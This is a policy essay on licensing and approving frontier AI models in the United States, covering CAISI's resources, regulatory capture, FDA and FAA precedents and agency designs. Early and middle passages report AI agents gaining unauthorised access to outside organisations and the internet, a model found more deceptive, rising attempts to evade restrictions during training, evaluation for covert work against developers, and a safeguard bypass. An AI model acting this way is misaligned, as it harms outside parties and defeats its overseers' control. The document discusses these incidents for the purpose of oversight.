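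In September another internal OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. By then it had cut off internet access for frontier training, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

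These incidents did far less damage than the disasters that licensing is supposed to prevent, but they show that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. A check at release can still be useful. The tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company still hopes to train further models from the same base.

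| Event in 2026 | Approval before release | Development licence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Would not have applied to the research model; GPT-5.6 already had clearance | Would have applied if it covered testing |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | Would not have applied to the tests | Would have applied if it covered testing, including by partners |
| An internal OpenAI model reaches the internet | Would not have applied | Would have applied |
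| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Would have applied | Would have applied to its training |

### When an approved model changes

A model can also become more dangerous after its release, as customers adapt it and users find better ways to prompt it. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a short instruction to reason step by step, which improved models' answers without any change to the models. They suggest that a developer repeat a light version of its risk assessment about every three months and before any large update, though they acknowledge that "large" would need a definition.

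If every update needed full approval, reviewers would fall behind. Suppose a developer updates its model monthly and each review takes 60 days. By the time the agency approves one version, the developer has two newer ones ready, and customers are using a model with faults that the company has already fixed.

Drug law avoids this by sorting changes according to their likely effect. A company that makes a major change to how it manufactures an approved drug needs the FDA's approval before selling the altered product. For a moderate change, it usually notifies the agency and waits 30 days, though it can make some moderate changes at once. It lists minor changes in an annual report. A company can also strengthen a safety warning on the label without waiting for FDA approval.

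The FAA likewise separates minor changes to an aircraft from major ones, and requires a new type certificate when a change is so extensive that the agency would have to examine nearly the whole design again. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on that judgement. The FAA approved it as an amended version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. New flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

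American regulators also differ in their power over products already in use. For most drugs, the FDA can ask a company for a recall but cannot order one, although it can begin withdrawing approval if the company refuses. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an aircraft until its operator has made the required repair. The agency grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

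An AI law could borrow the drug rules fairly directly. Larch could install a stronger filter the day it was ready and tell the agency afterwards, but it would need approval to weaken a filter or to let its model operate a customer's computer. Some changes would be hard to classify. A retrained filter might stop more questions about viruses and fewer about hacking, so the agency would need test results before it accepted that the filter was stronger. Users might also discover a new way to get more out of a model, which would leave the developer with no change of its own to report, so the agency would need the power to reopen an approval when new evidence appeared.

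A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restore an older version for everyone at once, but Anderljung and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing a model would be dangerous in some uses. A hospital emergency department that relied on a model, for instance, would need a replacement ready before a regulator switched the model off.

### Proposals to step in earlier

On 28 September OpenAI itself called for a check during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

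In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company was applying the idea: a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before customers can. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The stages resemble those in Salvador's plan, but OpenAI does the reviewing.

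OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* had already required safeguards during development for models that reached its "Critical" level of capability, and before deployment for models at the "High" level. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level for hacking in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, so the July break-in apparently involved models below that level. A government that waited for the Critical level before checking models in development would have started too late.

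Amodei's November outline would go further than OpenAI's internal reviews, because the government could block training as well as release if a model's capabilities passed set thresholds before its safeguards had improved enough. Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and it plans to test a 14-day wait before using a new model in research on its successors (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). That wait is much shorter than the one in his outline, so the trial will give only limited evidence of the burden such a law would impose. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside the company.

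Thresholds that apply during training need a measure that works on an unfinished model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about eight. A developer can calculate it at any point in a run. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would cross until monitoring had improved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify the milestone or who would verify it. Perplexity mainly measures what a model learns in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better hacker without improving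 its predictions, and OpenAI found that attempts to get around its restrictions became more frequent during a reinforcement-learning run that contributed to the Hugging Face model.

### The trouble with judging unfinished models

A verdict on a half-trained model may be out of date within weeks, because training continues to change it. Stopping the run during each review would solve that problem, but it could leave expensive computers idle. Under Salvador's plan, reviewers would intervene only when a model surprised its developer. Detecting a surprise is easier than deciding whether the model is safe, but the plan would not catch a dangerous ability that the developer had correctly predicted.

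Tests can also miss problems that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, employees trying out a model designed for long tasks encountered failures that earlier evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited use. If a regulator had barred all internal use until the tests were complete, OpenAI would not have learned what to test.

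Ben Lorica, a technology writer who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) who would set the criteria for judging internal models. He also doubts that lawmakers could limit AI's role in improving AI without defining it more clearly. An engineer might use a coding agent to repair a training program, or let it run experiments and choose the best result, and it is not obvious which of these a law should restrict. Lorica is sceptical of proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model can help with internal research. The public has no access to a laboratory's training systems, so public use may not reveal what a model would do with that access.

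Earlier review is also more intrusive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of the evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will place six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer. It argues that even this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. A government that wanted the same assessment at five developers at once would need 30 such specialists for that question alone. Each of them could also leak a model, and preventing leaks is one reason for licensing development.

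Anderljung and colleagues also worried that badly designed rules for development could slow AI safety research. For example, a researcher who wants to study deception might need permission to train a deceptive model.

Much of this difficulty comes from asking officials to judge the model. They could instead regulate the conditions in which a company trains and tests it, as the government does for work with dangerous germs. Lorica considers training security the least controversial of the proposals he examined. He would also require companies to watch for unauthorised activity by agents and report serious incidents. An inspector can check whether a test machine has internet access without knowing how capable the model is. Such outside checks can find faults a company has missed. In October, after OpenAI had tightened its security, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities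 in its internal systems.

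## Could an approval agency stay competent and independent?

The government would need reviewers who understand the technology about as well as the developers' own safety staff, whether they judged finished models, training runs or a company's security. It would also have to protect their judgements from pressure from the companies and the White House. CAISI, the obvious body to build on, had trouble with both in 2026.

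### Thirty people and $10 million a year

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, says it has roughly 30 employees. That is about $333,000 per employee for salary, computing and everything else. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, an average of more than $10 million every two hours.

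CAISI's allocation is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's because it also counts a loan from a federal technology fund, which brings CAISI's money to about $15 million this year. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer adds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

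If five developers each released four major models a year, and eight specialists spent six weeks on each model, the agency would need about 21 full-time reviewers. CAISI could just about manage that if the releases were evenly spaced. If the law also covered substantial changes to existing models, and this tripled the number of reviews, the agency would need 63 reviewers, which an office the size of Britain's could supply.

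These are small sums for a government, but Congress has been slow to provide them. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, which Rasser compares to the price of one F-35 fighter. Obernolte thinks it should be closer to $100 million. His bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million, the most that the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling allows, according to Transformer. More money would also help CAISI recruit. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Obernolte's committee that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wants to bring them in for "tours of duty".

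CAISI's existing staff are well regarded. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety. Yet Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because the companies choose what to list and CAISI found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

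Its leadership was a clearer problem. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started as director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST then ran the centre alongside his own job, and in November it still had no permanent director.

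Burns's removal points to a difficulty that a bigger budget would not solve. People who know how to test frontier models often learned to do it at one of the developers. A strict ban on hiring from developers would keep out many of the best testers, but without any restriction, staff would judge the work of former colleagues at a company they might hope to rejoin.

Competent testers also need officials to listen to them. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June shutdown, but that its results had little influence on a decision that cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders fought over. Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, relays reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of this period and could not talk to other agencies, though Transformer's sources say testing continued.

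Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that critics feared closer ties to the White House would lead to political interference and to findings being altered or muted to please the tech industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money. The British example suggests that such closeness is not the main danger. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute has continued to publish findings that embarrass large companies. By contrast, in June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

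### Who gains from a licence

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for regulatory capture. Hassabis rejected the charge. Altman had already asked the Senate in May for rules that would bind the few leading companies and spare start-ups and open-source developers. Meta had an interest too, since it gave away its models' parameters and a licensing requirement could have ended that.

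David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, saying the company was using "fear-mongering" to win favourable rules. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported California's disclosure law, whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks, a venture capitalist, still opposed approval in 2026. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model that July, he blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*.

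A company may sincerely fear its own technology and also profit from rules that its rivals cannot meet, so nobody can settle these disputes by guessing at motives. Legislators can look instead at whom a rule would burden. An exemption for small firms would remove most of the cost of entry.

An exemption would not prevent other kinds of capture. A leading developer could persuade the agency to adopt that developer's safety methods as the standard, and a competitor with a different design would then have to prove it was just as good. Companies could also use the agency against each other. Amazon, whose report led to the shutdown of Anthropic's models, develops its own models but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Rasser says that under the present arrangement, outcomes depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

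### What happened at the FDA and the FAA

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines. The fees paid for more staff, and reviews became much faster. They now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. The FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the law. Critics object to a regulator bargaining with the companies that fund it, though the FDA collects the fee whether or not it approves the drug.

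The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter was right, reviewers short of time approved some drugs they would otherwise have questioned further.

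Fees would make an AI agency more dependent on its payers than the FDA is. Hundreds of companies pay drug fees, while five developers would provide nearly all of an AI agency's income. If the agency's budget were $100 million, each developer would pay about $20 million a year, a small expense for companies of their size. But if one of them stopped making frontier models, the agency would lose a fifth of its income. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the total in law and dividing it among the remaining developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates.

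The FAA's experience with Boeing is more worrying. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the FAA had authorised more than 1,000 of the company's employees to check compliance on its behalf, and a few dozen federal staff supervised them. Boeing paid these employees and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey that House investigators later obtained, about four in ten respondents reported undue pressure. Boeing made the flight-control software much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

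Delegation made sense in principle because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. It failed because the FAA kept too few people who could tell when Boeing's account was wrong. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each person who acts on its behalf. An AI agency with CAISI's present staff would be tempted to rely on developers' own tests and would struggle to notice a misleading one.

### What a president could do

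Control over releases would give a president several ways to reward or punish companies. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release. Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", though it concerns the models the government buys.

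A president could also misuse the power by approving a model. Suppose the reviewers find that a model from a favoured company helps people make weapons, and the White House tells them to approve it anyway. A developer can go to court over a refusal, but nobody has an obvious right to challenge an approval. Congress would have to give somebody that right, or at least require the agency to publish its findings and protect reviewers who disagree with the decision.

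Opponents of licensing cite the administration's treatment of Anthropic. When the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. Three months later the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. Opponents argue that a president with a veto over every release could have done the same thing more easily.

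Rasser and Conner draw the opposite lesson, because all this happened without a licensing law. The record is also more mixed than simple revenge would suggest. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access, while another official pushed for demands closer to Sacks's views. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

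A statute could have given Anthropic written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge. It would also have added to the government's powers, and officials who expected to lose under the new law could still have used export controls. Conner therefore wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use. Anthropic's draft bill would address the same problem by barring every department except Commerce from suspending a model. Without such a provision, even a carefully written approval law would not have prevented the June shutdown.

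### Designs for a better gatekeeper

Policymakers have proposed several ways to organise the reviews. Some are designs for a complete institution, and others are rules that Congress could add to any of those designs.

| Design | Competence | Capture | Political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory review agency | Good if Congress pays for it | Public money and hiring rules help | Fixed terms and written findings help, but the president still chooses its leaders |
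| Industry-funded body | Steady money and higher salaries | The main weakness | Further from the White House, though a federal agency supervises it |
| Licensed private evaluators | Can pay market salaries | Developers may pick lenient ones | Harder to steer, unless officials threaten their licences |
| Deadline with release by default | No help | Rewards a developer that stalls | Stops officials from sitting on an application |
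| Published standards and court review | Little help | Outsiders can spot favours | Strong protection for a developer refused approval |

Rasser's proposal is the most detailed. He would use CAISI as the technical core of an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms. Congress would fund it directly so it would not depend on the industry. Staff would have to wait out a cooling-off period before joining a company they had reviewed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would check the agency's work, and the agency would close unless Congress periodically renewed it.

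The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly while the developer was running its own tests. If someone reported an acute danger in a model already on sale, the agency would have 72 hours to check that one claim against its earlier review. It could then order a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government.

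If this agency had existed on 12 June, Amazon would have sent it the method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and its staff would have spent the weekend trying to reproduce it. If the method gave attackers only modest help, the agency could have ordered Anthropic to repair the filter and monitor for further attempts. If it enabled something worse, the agency could have limited the model to selected customers until a repair was ready. Anthropic would have received a written finding it could respond to, and most customers would probably have kept their service. The agency could have reached a verdict in three days only if its earlier review had been thorough.

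Direct funding protects the agency from developers but not from Congress, which has kept CAISI's funding at $10 million for three years, or from a president who proposes cutting its budget. Fixed terms may also protect less than Rasser hopes. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent boards while they challenged their dismissals. Written findings seem a stronger safeguard, since a replacement director would have to publicly explain any change in the agency's position.

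Where the agency sits in government also matters. Transformer's sources in Congress say some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's main purpose is economic growth. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress split it up and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

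In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), independent members would hold a majority, and some would be winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

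At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for advisory testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The proposal would exempt start-ups and universities but cover open models and foreign ones. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

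The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day, though Altman had lobbied against government approval of releases only a month earlier. He may have preferred a predictable review to another call from the White House, and may also have expected a body that his company helped to fund to be easier to deal with.

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single brokerage can dominate it, but an AI body would depend on about five developers. An independent majority on the board would help if the developers did not choose the independent members. The body could pay salaries close to the industry's, which would largely solve Kratsios's recruiting problem. It might still struggle to use its strongest penalty. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, and a private body that kept a model off the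 market could expect a similar challenge.

Bessent helped develop a related plan at the Treasury. According to Eastland and Cook, it would create an independent regulator that reports to the SEC and gives both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Trump had not yet reviewed it when they wrote in July. Including banks would be useful because they lose money when AI helps criminals break into their systems, so they have reason to resist lax rules on hacking. No comparable industry would press as hard for strict tests on pathogens. Bessent later told a House committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. His own plan would need strong rules on who sits on the board to prevent such capture.

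Private evaluators could provide expertise without a large new agency. Under ARI's blueprint, the government would accredit them, supervise their checks on developers and direct some of their examinations. The government would have to go to court to block a model. The Great American AI Act draft would have had CAISI license evaluators, but Transformer notes that developers would not have had to follow the evaluators' recommendations.

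An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who chooses it. Rasser wants several accredited evaluators to compete, which would help if they competed to find faults. If developers choose, evaluators may compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, when the banks selling mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. Random assignment, which Anthropic suggested in June, would remove most of that incentive, but the government would still need enough staff to recognise poor work, which the FAA lacked in Boeing's case.

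Letting developers release a model if the agency misses its review deadline protects them from indefinite delay. But as Khan points out about OpenAI's plan, the review is only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. If CAISI could complete 10 reviews in a busy season and received 15 applications, five models would be released unexamined. A president could also help a friendly company avoid review by leaving agency posts vacant. The deadline works best if the agency has guaranteed funding and the clock stops while the developer has yet to provide required information.

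Published standards make favouritism easier to detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal responding to the June order, which sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. Under the proposal, NIST would consult the government's security agencies and publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and federally funded research centres would independently assess the tests. A hospital or power company that met the criteria could ask why it had not been chosen.

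Standards are also hard to keep current. In June Ball warned that a safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September. Congress could therefore write the procedure and the grounds for refusal into law and let the agency set the required test scores, publishing any changes for a short comment period. Courts could check whether the agency had followed its own rules and given a reason supported by evidence. They would be much less able to judge whether its testers had understood the model, so court review cannot make up for a weak agency.
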